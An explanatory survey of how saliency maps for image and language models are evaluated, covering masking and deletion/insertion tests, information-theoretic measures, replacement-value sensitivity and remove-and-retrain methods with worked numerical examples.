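# Evaluating how much predictive information saliency maps capture

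## Saliency maps, masking tests and predictive information

A saliency map, also called a feature attribution, gives each feature of an input a score that should reflect how much that feature mattered to one prediction of a machine-learning model. The features may be pixels, words or moments in a recording. For an image classifier, the scores have the same layout as the image, so people usually draw them as a heatmap on top of it. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) give a typical use in *RISE*. A standard image classifier predicted "cow" for a photograph of several sheep, and their map located the evidence for "cow" on the one black sheep. They suspected that the training images contained few black sheep.

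It is hard to check whether a saliency map is right because nobody has the correct scores to compare it with. Boxes that people draw around objects are a poor substitute. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a classifier may recognise cows by the grass they stand on. A map that highlights the grass is then correct about the classifier even though it misses the cow. Evaluators therefore test faithfulness, which is how well the map reflects what the model used to make its prediction. They hide the features that the map ranks high or low, run the model again and see how the prediction changes. However, the result also depends on what they replace the hidden features with.

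### Where the scores come from

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the main methods into a common notation, where f(x) is the model's score for the class in question and xᵢ is feature i. Six families of methods matter for the tests.

- Gradient: |∂f/∂xᵢ|, the rate at which the class score moves as the feature changes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed it for a deep image classifier with a single backward pass through the network.
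- Gradient times input: xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, so a feature whose value is zero always scores zero.
- Integrated gradients: (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the straight line from a baseline input x′, often all zeros, to x. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- SmoothGrad: the average of many gradient maps, each computed after adding random noise to the input.
- Class activation maps, such as Grad-CAM: a weighted sum of the feature maps in a late layer of an image network, enlarged to the size of the image.
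- Shapley-based methods, such as SHAP: the average change in the output when a feature joins those already present, taken over every order in which the features could arrive.

These definitions can give different scores even when each is applied correctly. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the model f = x₁ · x₂ at the input (1, 1). Integrated gradients with baseline (0, 0) gives each feature ½. With baseline (1, 0), the scores are 0 and 1, because only the second feature changes between the baseline and the input. Methods also give different results on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Which features appear to have mattered therefore depends a good deal on the method, so users need some way to choose one.

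### The masking test

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, set out a procedure that later work still follows in outline:

1. Compute the map and sort the features, or small regions of them, by score.
2. Hide the first few by writing other values in their place. The rule that supplies those values is the masking operator. It might write zeros, a blur, random noise or an interpolation from the neighbouring pixels.
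3. Run the model on the altered input and record its output for the class, or its accuracy if the test covers a whole dataset.
4. Hide the next few and run the model again, and so on.
5. Plot the output against the share of features hidden, and take an area under or over the curve.

The evaluator can hide features in two natural orders. MoRF (most relevant first) starts with the top-ranked features, and a good map should make the curve fall quickly. LeRF (least relevant first) starts with the lowest-ranked features, and a good map should keep the curve high for as long as possible.

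Suppose an image is divided into four tiles, and the model gives "goldfish" a probability of 0.95 on the intact image. Hiding the tiles one by one in MoRF order lowers the probability to 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and finally 0.05, while hiding them in LeRF order lowers it to 0.93, 0.85, 0.60 and finally 0.05. If the points are joined by straight lines, the area under the MoRF curve is 0.30 and the area under the LeRF curve is 0.72. The difference, 0.42, is a convenient single score for the map.

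Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, test the masking operator by checking that a random ranking produces no gap. They reason that a map without information should score zero. This check is weaker than it looks, because reversing a random order gives another random order, so the two curves coincide on average whatever replaces the hidden features. A gap that persists must come from too few random draws or from an asymmetry in how the ranking was made. The older use of the random baseline, which compares a map's MoRF curve with the curve for a random order, is more informative.

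Samek and colleagues made that comparison with 5,040 images from each of three datasets. They replaced the 100 top-ranked regions, each 9 × 9 pixels, with uniform random values one at a time, covering 15.7% of the image in total. Their score, the area over the perturbation curve, is the drop f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) averaged over the steps k = 0 to L and over all the images. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which redistributes the output score back through the network layer by layer, scored best on all three datasets. Sebastian Bach, one of Samek's co-authors, had led the work that introduced this method. Gradient maps scored much worse, and on one dataset they did worse than the random order. Samek and colleagues attributed this to differences between that dataset and the network's training images. The gradient describes the network's behaviour in a small neighbourhood of the input, and they argued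 that training had not properly shaped that behaviour for such images. The same concern applies to the test itself, because an image with a hundred squares of noise is also out of distribution, unlike anything in the training data.

### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed a version of the test with two curves. For deletion, they remove pixels from most to least important and plot the class probability; a small area under the curve is good. For insertion, they start from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restore the pixels in the same order; a large area is good. Deletion is the same as MoRF. Insertion is closely related to LeRF, since both leave the top-ranked pixels visible and hide the rest. With the same masking operator, insertion and LeRF would produce the same images in opposite order.

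Petsiuk and colleagues used different operators for deletion and insertion. For deletion they set pixels to a constant, because a good classifier can often restore a small blurred patch from its surroundings, so blurring hardly lowers the score. For insertion they preferred a blurred copy of the image to a plain canvas, where the classifier may mistake a pasted oval region for a balloon. The blurred canvas avoids such sharp edges, and it raised the scores of every method. Both choices are sensible, and they show that replacement values were already being tuned early in this literature.

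Deletion and insertion curves favor different kinds of saliency map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that concentrated maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps do better on insertion, where each further patch of secondary evidence helps to rebuild the object. The paper argues for deletion because it starts from the real image, whereas the paper's version of insertion starts from a black one, far from any natural input. That argument covers only the early part of the deletion curve, since a long enough deletion run also ends at a blank image. The preference also favors the paper's own method, which scores best on deletion, while the method from *RISE* scores best on insertion.

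### Entropy, mutual information and accuracy

So far the vertical axis has shown a model's output. One can also ask how well the best possible predictor could predict the class from the remaining features, which depends only on the data.

Information theory answers in bits. The entropy of a class label C is

H(C) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c),

the average uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the input. A label with two equally common classes has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(C|X) is the average uncertainty left after observing the features X, and the mutual information is the difference,

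I(X; C) = H(C) − H(C|X).

Here, "predictive information" means the mutual information between the features and the class label. It is zero when the features are independent of the class, and it cannot exceed the class entropy H(C).

Take a balanced two-class label and a feature with two values that agrees with the label 90% of the time, whichever class it is. After seeing the feature, an observer is 90% sure of the class. The uncertainty left is H(0.9), where H(p) is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities p and 1 − p:

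H(0.9) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

So the feature carries 1 − 0.47 ≈ 0.53 bits, and the best accuracy anyone can reach with it is 90%.

Does 0.53 bits always mean 90%? It does not. For two equally common classes, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, restate older results that confine the best accuracy to a range:

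(I + 1)/2 ≤ best accuracy ≤ H⁻¹(1 − I),

where H⁻¹ returns the probability between ½ and 1 that has the given entropy. At 0.53 bits the range runs from about 77% to 90%. The reason for the spread is that mutual information is an average. Each value s of the features allows some accuracy a(s), and the information is the average of 1 − H(a(s)) over those values. This function is convex, flat near 50% and steep near 100%, so a few certain cases contribute as much information as many fairly confident ones. The 90% feature sits at the upper limit because it is equally reliable every time. A feature that reveals the class outright in 53% of cases and is blank in the rest also carries 0.53 bits, but the best predictor then scores 0.53 + 0.47 × ½ ≈ 77%.

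Rong and colleagues use these limits to justify mutual information as a proxy for accuracy when an evaluator trains a new classifier on the masked inputs. They argue that more information "almost always leads to higher accuracy". This is a fair rule of thumb, but exceptions are easy to construct. For example, a feature that reveals the class in 60% of cases carries 0.60 bits but allows 80% accuracy, which is lower than the 0.53-bit feature above allows.

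Accuracy can also stay the same when information is removed. If a predictor has two readings, each right 90% of the time with independent errors, the two together carry 0.74 bits. Yet the best accuracy is still 90%, because the predictor can only guess when the readings conflict. Hiding one reading therefore leaves accuracy unchanged, although it removes 0.21 bits. Log-loss would reflect the difference because it scores the predicted probabilities and not just the winning class.

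### What a redundant copy does to the test

Suppose we add an exact copy, X₂, of the single 90% feature, X₁, from earlier. The pair still carries 0.53 bits, and so does either feature alone. Hiding either one loses nothing as long as the other is visible, and the information falls to zero only when both are hidden. The question of how much information is "in X₁" therefore has no single answer, because X₁ carries 0.53 bits by itself and adds none once X₂ is visible.

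This redundancy affects masking tests of a trained model. If the model uses X₁ and ignores its copy, X₂, a faithful map gives X₁ the whole score. Replacing X₁ with a coin flip and running the same model lowers its accuracy from 90% to 50%, as the map implies. But a new classifier trained with X₁ hidden uses X₂ and still scores 90%, so the map's top-scored feature appears not to matter. Both measurements are correct, because the first tests this particular model and the second tests the data. A Shapley split of the information would give each feature 0.27 bits, which describes neither the model's reliance on X₁ nor the loss from hiding one feature.

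Real data rarely contains exact copies, but adjacent pixels, repeated words and successive samples of a sound are often near copies of each other. Petsiuk and colleagues saw an example of this redundancy when their classifiers filled in blurred patches from the surroundings.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Papers on saliency tests often write "information" for several different things, and a good part of the disagreement between tests comes from there.

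One measure of predictive information is the mutual information between the visible features and the class. It depends only on the data, not on a model, and doesn't reflect how hard the information is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with intercepted encrypted messages. The ciphertext has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would reveal them, but it is useless to a reader who cannot break the code.

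What a given model can use is therefore a separate quantity. Xu and colleagues define it by fixing a set V of allowed predictors. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average log-loss that any member of V achieves when it predicts Y from X, and H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest it achieves without seeing X. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller set, processing the data can increase usable information. For example, decrypting a message adds no mutual information about the plans it describes, but it adds a great deal that a human reader can use. Similarly, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a neural network representation which encodes the class in a highly non-linear form may have high total information but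 low usable information.

Mutual information is hard to estimate for inputs as large as images, and the error of common estimators can become very large as the true value increases. Estimating usable information only requires fitting a predictor from V and measuring its loss, and Xu and colleagues prove bounds on the estimation error when V is not too complex. An evaluator who trains a classifier on masked images is in effect estimating usable information, with V set by the classifier's architecture.

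If V contains only one trained network and all constant guesses, the usable information is the label's entropy minus the network's log-loss, or zero if the network does worse than the best constant guess. A network can score low on this measure even when it uses the right feature. If it assigns 99% probability to the label indicated by the 90% feature, its accuracy is still 90%, but it extracts only 0.32 of the 0.53 bits because its confident errors add heavily to the log-loss.

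Sensitivity is how much the model's output changes when a feature's value changes, and gradients measure it for very small changes. Simonyan and colleagues describe large values in the gradient map as marking the pixels that need to change least to affect the class score most. Samek and colleagues object that this shows what would raise or lower the model's score for "car", but not what in the current image is evidence for a car.

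A model's output can be sensitive to an uninformative feature or insensitive to an informative one. A pixel at the edge of the frame that is black, with value zero, in every training image carries no information about the class. In a simple linear classifier, training never changes that pixel's weight, because the update is proportional to the pixel's value. The weight stays at its random initial value, so turning the pixel white may change the score sharply. Conversely, a model may rely heavily on a feature and be so certain of its prediction that the output has levelled off. The gradient there is close to zero, so a gradient map gives the feature almost no credit.

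### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input, limited in size, chosen to exploit the model's sensitivity and make its output wrong. In images, the change can be too small for a person to notice.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the adversary's problem as a maximisation. Fix a set of allowed changes, commonly every change that moves no pixel by more than ε. Then find the allowed change that makes the model's loss L on the true label y as large as possible. The standard way to search is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

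xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) ).

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss. Taking its sign discards the magnitude, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by the same small step α. The projection Π pulls any pixel that has left the permitted range back into it. With ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, a pixel that starts at 0.50 and is pushed up at every step reaches 0.53 after three steps and stays there. The method increases the loss, so "descent" refers to the loss with its sign reversed. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes a single step with α = ε.

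PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst change to an image, because the loss can have many local maxima. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different places but with very similar losses and no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone will do much better, but conceded that isolated, much worse perturbations could exist. If PGD fails to break a model, that is decent evidence, though not proof, that the model is robust to such attacks.

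In saliency tests, a small adversarial change can ruin a prediction while destroying hardly any information. Suppose the 90% feature takes the values 0 and 1, and the adversary can move it by at most 0.1. The altered values stay close to 0 or 1, so rounding them recovers the full 0.53 bits. If the model fails anyway, the failure shows sensitivity to that feature rather than a loss of class information.

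### Choosing the values or choosing the mask

An adversary in a masking test can control two things, and they lead to rather different tests.

The adversary can choose the values. The saliency map fixes which features to replace, and the adversary supplies what goes there. Hsieh and colleagues write the altered input as

x′ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ x_adv,

where M is 1 for the selected features and 0 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies feature by feature, and x_adv is the result of running PGD on the whole input. This has the form of any other masking test, with the adversarial values taking the place of the zeros or the blur. If the map is faithful, replacing its top-ranked features should do more damage than replacing its bottom-ranked ones.

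The adversary can instead choose which features the mask shows, while the replacement rule stays fixed and every visible feature keeps its true value. In the photograph of the sheep, if a mask hid everything except the black sheep, the classifier would probably predict "cow", even though every visible pixel would be genuine. This kind of search tests whether a selection of real evidence can support a wrong label. The mask's shape can also influence the prediction, apart from any pixel it reveals.

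The two searches also need different methods. PGD applies directly to values because they vary continuously, but masks are discrete. There are about 10²⁷ ways to show 20 tiles out of a 14 × 14 grid, too many for an evaluator to try. An evaluator can instead let each entry of the mask take any value between 0 and 1, follow the gradient, and penalise masks that are large or ragged. Sarpong and Commey describe this approach among the methods that produce saliency maps. However many model runs it uses, either search returns only the worst case it found, which may not be the worst possible.

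## Fixed replacement values, with and without retraining

The simplest masking operator writes the same value into every hidden feature. For images, that value is usually black, mid-grey or the average colour of the training set. This takes almost no computation and is easy to reproduce. But how much a constant changes an image depends on the original pixels, so a black square erases a white wall but leaves a black cat almost unchanged.

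### The best map depends on the replacement

The effect is easiest to see in a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b. Replacing feature i with a constant c lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − c). The deletion score sums the outputs over all steps, so replacing a feature early lowers every later term as well. The best ranking therefore puts the features with the largest wᵢ(xᵢ − c) first.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) proves this for c = 0, which they describe as the most common choice. In a linear model, four methods produce this order and tie for the best score: gradient times input, integrated gradients from an all-zero baseline, the method from *RISE*, and occlusion, which scores a feature by how far the output drops without it. The same reasoning applies to other constants. If the evaluator fills with grey, integrated gradients with a grey baseline scores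 best.

The replacement value can change which map scores best, even when the model and input stay the same. For example, if two features have values 0.9 and 0.6 and weights 1 and 2, replacing each with zero lowers the output by 0.9 and 1.2 respectively, so the best-scoring map ranks the feature with weight 2 first. Replacing each with a grey of 0.5 lowers the output by 0.4 and 0.2, so the best-scoring map ranks the feature with weight 1 first.

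In another proposition, Picard and colleagues have the evaluator add a random amount between 0 and 1 to each hidden feature. They conclude that the best order goes by wᵢ alone, largest first, as in the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. The order does depend on wᵢ alone, but their direction looks wrong. The noise averages ½, so it raises the output by ½wᵢ on average, and "hiding" a feature with a large positive weight raises the class score. In the example, the intact output is 2.1 (with b = 0). Following the gradient gives expected outputs of 3.1 and then 3.6, while the opposite order gives 2.6 and then 3.6, which is the better deletion score. If the noise averaged zero, all orders would tie. The wider point still holds, since the best map changes with the replacement. Out-of-distribution inputs can't explain that change, because a linear model behaves the same way everywhere.

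Deep networks show the same instability. Picard and colleagues ran the deletion test on ResNet-50, a standard convolutional classifier, with more than 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection of labelled images in 1,000 classes. They compared over 15 saliency methods under a range of replacements: random noise, single values such as zero or the mean, local operations such as shuffling nearby pixels, and filters that keep only part of the image's frequency spectrum. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement, so an evaluator could favour a particular method by looking for a replacement that ranks it highly. Deletion rankings were just as unstable on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

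Insertion rankings were much steadier on ResNet-50, but Picard and colleagues think the stability is misleading. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, so they measured how unusual each partly filled image was by comparing the network's internal representation of it with the closest representation of a training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score accumulated on images that were out of distribution by this measure, whereas most of the deletion score came from in-distribution images. They argue that a map does well on insertion if it quickly restores whatever brings the image back into distribution. That is plausible, though a stable ranking could also mean that insertion measures real differences between the maps.

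Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get a ranking that depends less on the replacement. When Picard and colleagues tested this on 12 methods with 10 replacements, the ranking still varied with the replacement. They suspect that the earlier result was more encouraging because it came from testing only replacements that remove little information.

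### Removing information while staying in distribution

Picard and colleagues argue that a good replacement should remove as much class information as possible from the hidden region while keeping the image close to the training data. They measure removal by how far the network's logits (its raw class scores, before conversion to probabilities) fall as the replacement covers more of the image. They measure closeness by the nearest-neighbour distance from the insertion analysis. None of the existing replacements did well on both measures. Those that lowered the logits more also moved the images further out of distribution.

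The removal measure captures one model's response, not predictive information in bits. Low logits show that this network no longer detects much evidence, but another classifier might.

Constant replacement values can also affect the network's prediction. When Picard and colleagues covered the whole image with the replacement, the network still confidently predicted a class for most of the replacements they tried. A generative model that paints in a realistic background avoids unnatural patches, but it can restore or add to the evidence the classifier uses. For example, if a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the generator repaints the snow when the evaluator hides it and adds more snow when the evaluator hides the dog. Picard and colleagues conclude that the replacement should depend on the model but not on the image.

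They therefore search for one image per network that brings the activations just before the final layer to zero. To keep it natural-looking, they fix the strength of each spatial frequency at the dataset's average and adjust only the phases. This image gave a better trade-off than the other replacements. Some of that improvement is expected from the setup, because they chose the image to zero the final layer's inputs and then scored it by the logits, which that layer produces. A better trade-off also doesn't establish that the resulting ranking of saliency methods is more accurate. Establishing that would require maps whose correctness is known in advance.

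### Training a map on the curves

*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) uses deletion and insertion as training objectives for a network that produces saliency maps. Both scores depend on sorting the pixels, and a sorted order changes in jumps, so it gives no usable gradient. The paper replaces the sort with a soft version, a table of numbers between 0 and 1 that spreads each region over several possible ranks. Regions near the cut-off are then partly blended into the replacement image, which makes the whole calculation smooth. The loss is the area under the deletion curve minus the area under the insertion curve, plus a small penalty on isolated peaks.

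On ImageNet with the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the trained maps had a deletion score of 0.138 and an insertion score of 0.611, averaged over black, mean-coloured and blurred replacements. The strongest competitor, a method that removes subsets of patches, scored 0.142 and 0.638. After three more training steps on each test image, the trained maps improved to about 0.12 and 0.65, better than the competitor on both scores.

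If a map has been trained on the curves, a good score mainly shows that the optimisation worked. The map may have learned which pixels disrupt the classifier's output when changed, whether or not they are evidence for the class. Schinagl and colleagues warn that training at the level of single pixels could exploit high-frequency artefacts and weaknesses of the particular architecture, so they hide whole regions on a grid of varying size and position. They also acknowledge that the two scores are proxies and are sensitive to the choice of replacement image.

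Another result from Schinagl and colleagues gives further reason to doubt the curves. They took a map-producing network trained for another transformer, ViT-B/32, and tested its maps on ViT-B/16. On correctly classified images, the insertion score minus the deletion score was 0.650, against 0.715 for the network trained for ViT-B/16. A rival method that optimises the curves separately for every image, directly on ViT-B/16, scored 0.624. Maps made for a different classifier therefore scored higher than maps tuned to the classifier under test. Schinagl and colleagues reasonably suggest that classifiers which get an image right tend to rely on similar parts of the object. If so, a high score does little to show whether a map describes this particular classifier or just locates the object.

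The maps also scored best on ROAD, a variant of the masking test that fills hidden pixels by interpolation, and near the top on a benchmark that compares maps with object outlines. But ROAD is still a masking test on the same classifier, and a map can match an object's outline without being faithful to the classifier, as the example of cows on grass showed.

A more informative check used a planted shortcut. Schinagl and colleagues added a small white circle to every training image of sunglasses and fine-tuned the classifier, which then classified all circle-marked sunglasses correctly. The map-producing network, trained on the original classifier, at first highlighted the ordinary features of sunglasses and missed the circle. Over five training steps against the fine-tuned classifier, the highlighted area moved to the circle. This tests the map against a known answer, which the curves cannot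 do, but it is an illustration and not a measured success rate.

### Equal numbers of words in language models

Constant replacements cause a different unfairness in text. A language model represents each word or word fragment as a vector, its embedding, and an evaluator can hide a word by setting the embedding to zero. Zhao and Shan had introduced a soft version of this test, in which each word survives at random with a probability equal to its saliency score sᵢ. The evaluator compares the model's probabilities for the next word before and after masking, using the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If D₀ is that distance when every embedding is zero, the two scores are

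soft sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D_keep) / D₀,

soft comprehensiveness = D_remove / D₀.

Here D_keep is the distance when each word i is kept with probability sᵢ, and D_remove is the distance when it is kept with probability 1 − sᵢ. High values are good for both.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that the average saliency score determines how many words are kept. A map with higher scores keeps more words in the sufficiency test and removes more in the comprehensiveness test, which improves its results on both. A map that gave every word a score of 1 would contain no information about which words mattered, yet it would have perfect sufficiency, because that test would remove no words, and a comprehensiveness of 1, because that test would remove all of them.

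Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average becomes a target π. Suppose one method scores four words 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and another scores them 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The order is the same, but the first method keeps 3 words on average and the second keeps 1.2. For π = 0.5 the exponents are about 2.56 and 0.535, which turn the scores into 0.76, 0.56, 0.40 and 0.27 for the first method and 0.76, 0.53, 0.42 and 0.29 for the second. The two sets of scores are now almost the same, as they should be. Evaluators can repeat this for many values of π and plot a curve. A high sufficiency at small π means that a few words contain most of the information the model needs.

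Huang and Chan applied the corrected scores to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, two decoder-only models, which generate text one piece at a time from the preceding text. The tasks included classification and open-ended generation. Their own gradient-based method did well on comprehensiveness, but no method dominated on sufficiency. They ran the test in two modes. In the first, the model recomputes its attention (the weights for how much each word draws on the others) from the masked text. In the second, it keeps the attention from the original text, so changes in output come mainly from hiding the words' content.

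The correction equalises the expected number of surviving words, which is not quite the same as the "retained information" in the title, because keeping "not" counts the same as keeping "the". Zeroed embeddings may also be out of distribution for the model, and matching π doesn't fix this.

### Retraining on the masked data

The tests so far run a trained model on inputs unlike those it learned from. If accuracy falls, the evaluator cannot tell whether the hidden pixels mattered or the grey patches confused the model. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the two with a procedure called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

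1. Train a classifier and compute a saliency map for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In every image, replace a share of the pixels, starting from the top-ranked ones, with the mean colour. The shares are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%.
3. Train a new classifier of the same architecture from scratch on the altered training set. Do this five times, because training runs vary.
4. Measure accuracy on the altered test set. The lower it is, the better the map.

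The new classifier is trained on images with the grey patches, so it can learn to ignore them. Hooker and colleagues first tried the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They ranked the features in reverse, with the least informative first. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, as it would if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they had removed 75% of the features and began removing the informative ones.

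ResNet-50 scored 76.68% on intact ImageNet images. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the altered images being unfamiliar to the original network. The remaining 10% of the pixels, scattered evenly, still hold most of what a classifier needs because neighbouring pixels are so similar.

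Hooker and colleagues tested plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. Surprisingly, removing the pixels these methods ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels. This held on ImageNet, a food dataset and a bird dataset, at every share of pixels removed. SmoothGrad was no better. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, both did far better than random. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered more widely over the image.

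Retraining also changes what the test measures, because the new classifier is not the one that the maps describe. It can use a redundant copy that the old one did not use, as in the earlier example. Hooker and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend testing many removal levels, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy is removed. That would detect redundancy across the dataset, but it would not prevent a faithful map from scoring badly before that point.

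The procedure also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues produced 540 modified datasets for 18 saliency methods. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used ROAR with eight methods, five removal levels and three training runs each, for a total of 120 networks. That was too many to train on ImageNet, so it ran the test on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes.

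### A better score with no more information

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, attack ROAR with the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. It states that processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about its source. Let A be a saliency map of the input X, and let Z stand for the model together with the saliency method. If someone transforms A by a rule k that has no access to the model, the image or the label, then

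I(Z; k(A) | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X).

Some rules for transforming a saliency map, such as blurring it, add no information about the model for a given input. Song and colleagues argue that if blurring still improves the ROAR score, a better score is not by itself evidence of a more informative map.

They construct a small example in which a map with no connection to any model scores higher on ROAR than a map that reveals information about the model. The input is two independent fair coin flips, and the label equals the first flip. The informative map ranks the first flip higher for one half of the possible models and the second flip higher for the other half, so it reveals exactly which half the model belongs to. ROAR hides the top-ranked flip. Averaged over the models, the masked input keeps 0.34 bits about the label, and the best retrained classifier is right 75% of the time. With a fixed map that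 always ranks the first flip higher, the masked input keeps 0 bits and accuracy falls to 50%, so the fixed map gets the better ROAR score.

For real images, Song and colleagues used CIFAR-10, the house-number dataset SVHN and the bird dataset CUB-200. They processed each map with either a slight Gaussian blur or max-pooling, which gives each pixel the highest saliency value in its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. Then they removed 10, 30 or 50% of the pixels and retrained, averaging the results over five runs. Blurring lowered accuracy, and so improved the ROAR score, in 76 of 81 comparisons, and max-pooling did so in 74. The effect was strongest on CUB-200. Grad-CAM was the exception, probably because its maps are already coarse and a small blur hardly changes them. ROAD scores also improved, in 78 of 81 comparisons with blurring and 76 with max-pooling.

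These counts don't show how much the score improved, and Song and colleagues note that some of the differences are small. The theoretical argument also has a gap, because the inequality limits the total information in a map, whereas ROAR uses only a thresholded version of it. Blurring can average out noise, so the thresholded map might follow the model's real evidence more closely, just as decrypting a message makes it more useful without adding information. Song and colleagues also note that the inequality doesn't determine which of the two masked images retains more information about the model. An improvement after blurring therefore doesn't prove that the score is wrong.

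A comparison of two random masks is harder to explain away. One hides random single pixels and the other hides a single random rectangle of the same total area. Neither has anything to do with a model, so both should count as equally uninformative. Yet the retrained accuracies on CUB-200 were far apart:

| Share hidden | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
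| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

The rectangle does better by up to 57 percentage points because it leaves no nearby pixels from which to guess the missing ones. Real saliency methods seem to benefit in the same way. Song and colleagues measured the total variation of each map, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, which is low for a blurry map. Across the saliency methods, a linear fit on total variation explained 82% to 95% of the variance in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed. That leaves little variance for faithfulness to explain separately. The smoother methods may also be more faithful, and there are too few methods to tell from a correlation whether smoothness or faithfulness is responsible. But the result casts doubt on the original ranking, because the two best methods there removed whole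 objects, and random scattered pixels are the easiest baseline to beat for a method that removes pixels in clumps. Song and colleagues recommend keeping ROAR and reporting total variation next to the score.

### Keeping the top-ranked pixels

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation for the poor results of gradient methods under ROAR. Many saliency maps give negative scores to features that count against the predicted class. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so pixels with strongly negative scores remain, and these can be very informative.

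Suppose a feature appears in 40% of the images of class A and 80% of the images of class B, where both classes are equally common and no other class has it. A model treats it as evidence for B. The feature gets a positive score in images of B, so ROAR removes it there, but it gets a negative score in images of A and stays. Before the removal, a third of the images with this feature belonged to A. Afterwards all of them do, so the retrained classifier will learn to use the feature as a perfect marker of A.

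The original study already contained evidence for part of this explanation. When Hooker and colleagues squared the gradient methods' scores, so that strongly negative pixels were also removed first, the methods went from worse than random to slightly better than random. So the sign probably explains why the unsquared scores did worse. It doesn't explain the large lead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, because squaring alone produced only a small gain.

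One remedy is to rank by magnitude, but Cai and colleagues prefer to reverse the test by keeping the top-ranked pixels, replacing the rest and retraining. High accuracy then counts in the map's favor. Hooker and colleagues had tried this in an appendix and found that it hardly separated the methods. Cai and colleagues reply that the original comparison mixed signed and unsigned maps, which made ROAR appear to separate the methods better than it did.

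They tested the reversed version on MNIST's handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, and STL-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. The table gives the accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels and retraining. "Remove" is ROAR, which leaves the lowest-ranked tenth of the pixels, and "keep" leaves the highest-ranked tenth.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 78.6% | 63.3% | 60.2% |
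| Gradient, remove | 88.9% | 74.1% | 62.2% |
| Gradient, keep | 94.4% | 72.6% | 60.4% |
| SmoothGrad, remove | 89.3% | 84.2% | 65.9% |
| SmoothGrad, keep | 97.3% | 83.5% | 62.7% |
| Integrated gradients, remove | 97.0% | 79.5% | 60.7% |
| Integrated gradients, keep | 99.0% | 83.9% | 72.0% |

Every method does worse than random under "remove", as Hooker and colleagues had found, but at least slightly better than random under "keep", where integrated gradients performs best on all three datasets.

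In the CIFAR-10 column, keeping the lowest-ranked tenth of the pixels gives slightly higher accuracy than keeping the highest-ranked tenth, for both SmoothGrad and the plain gradient. Both sets give much higher accuracy than random pixels. This fits the claim that negative scores mark informative pixels, but it also means that a method can pass the keep test by a wide margin when its top-ranked pixels are no more useful than its bottom-ranked ones. The positions of the kept pixels may also reveal the class, a leak that affects any test with retraining.

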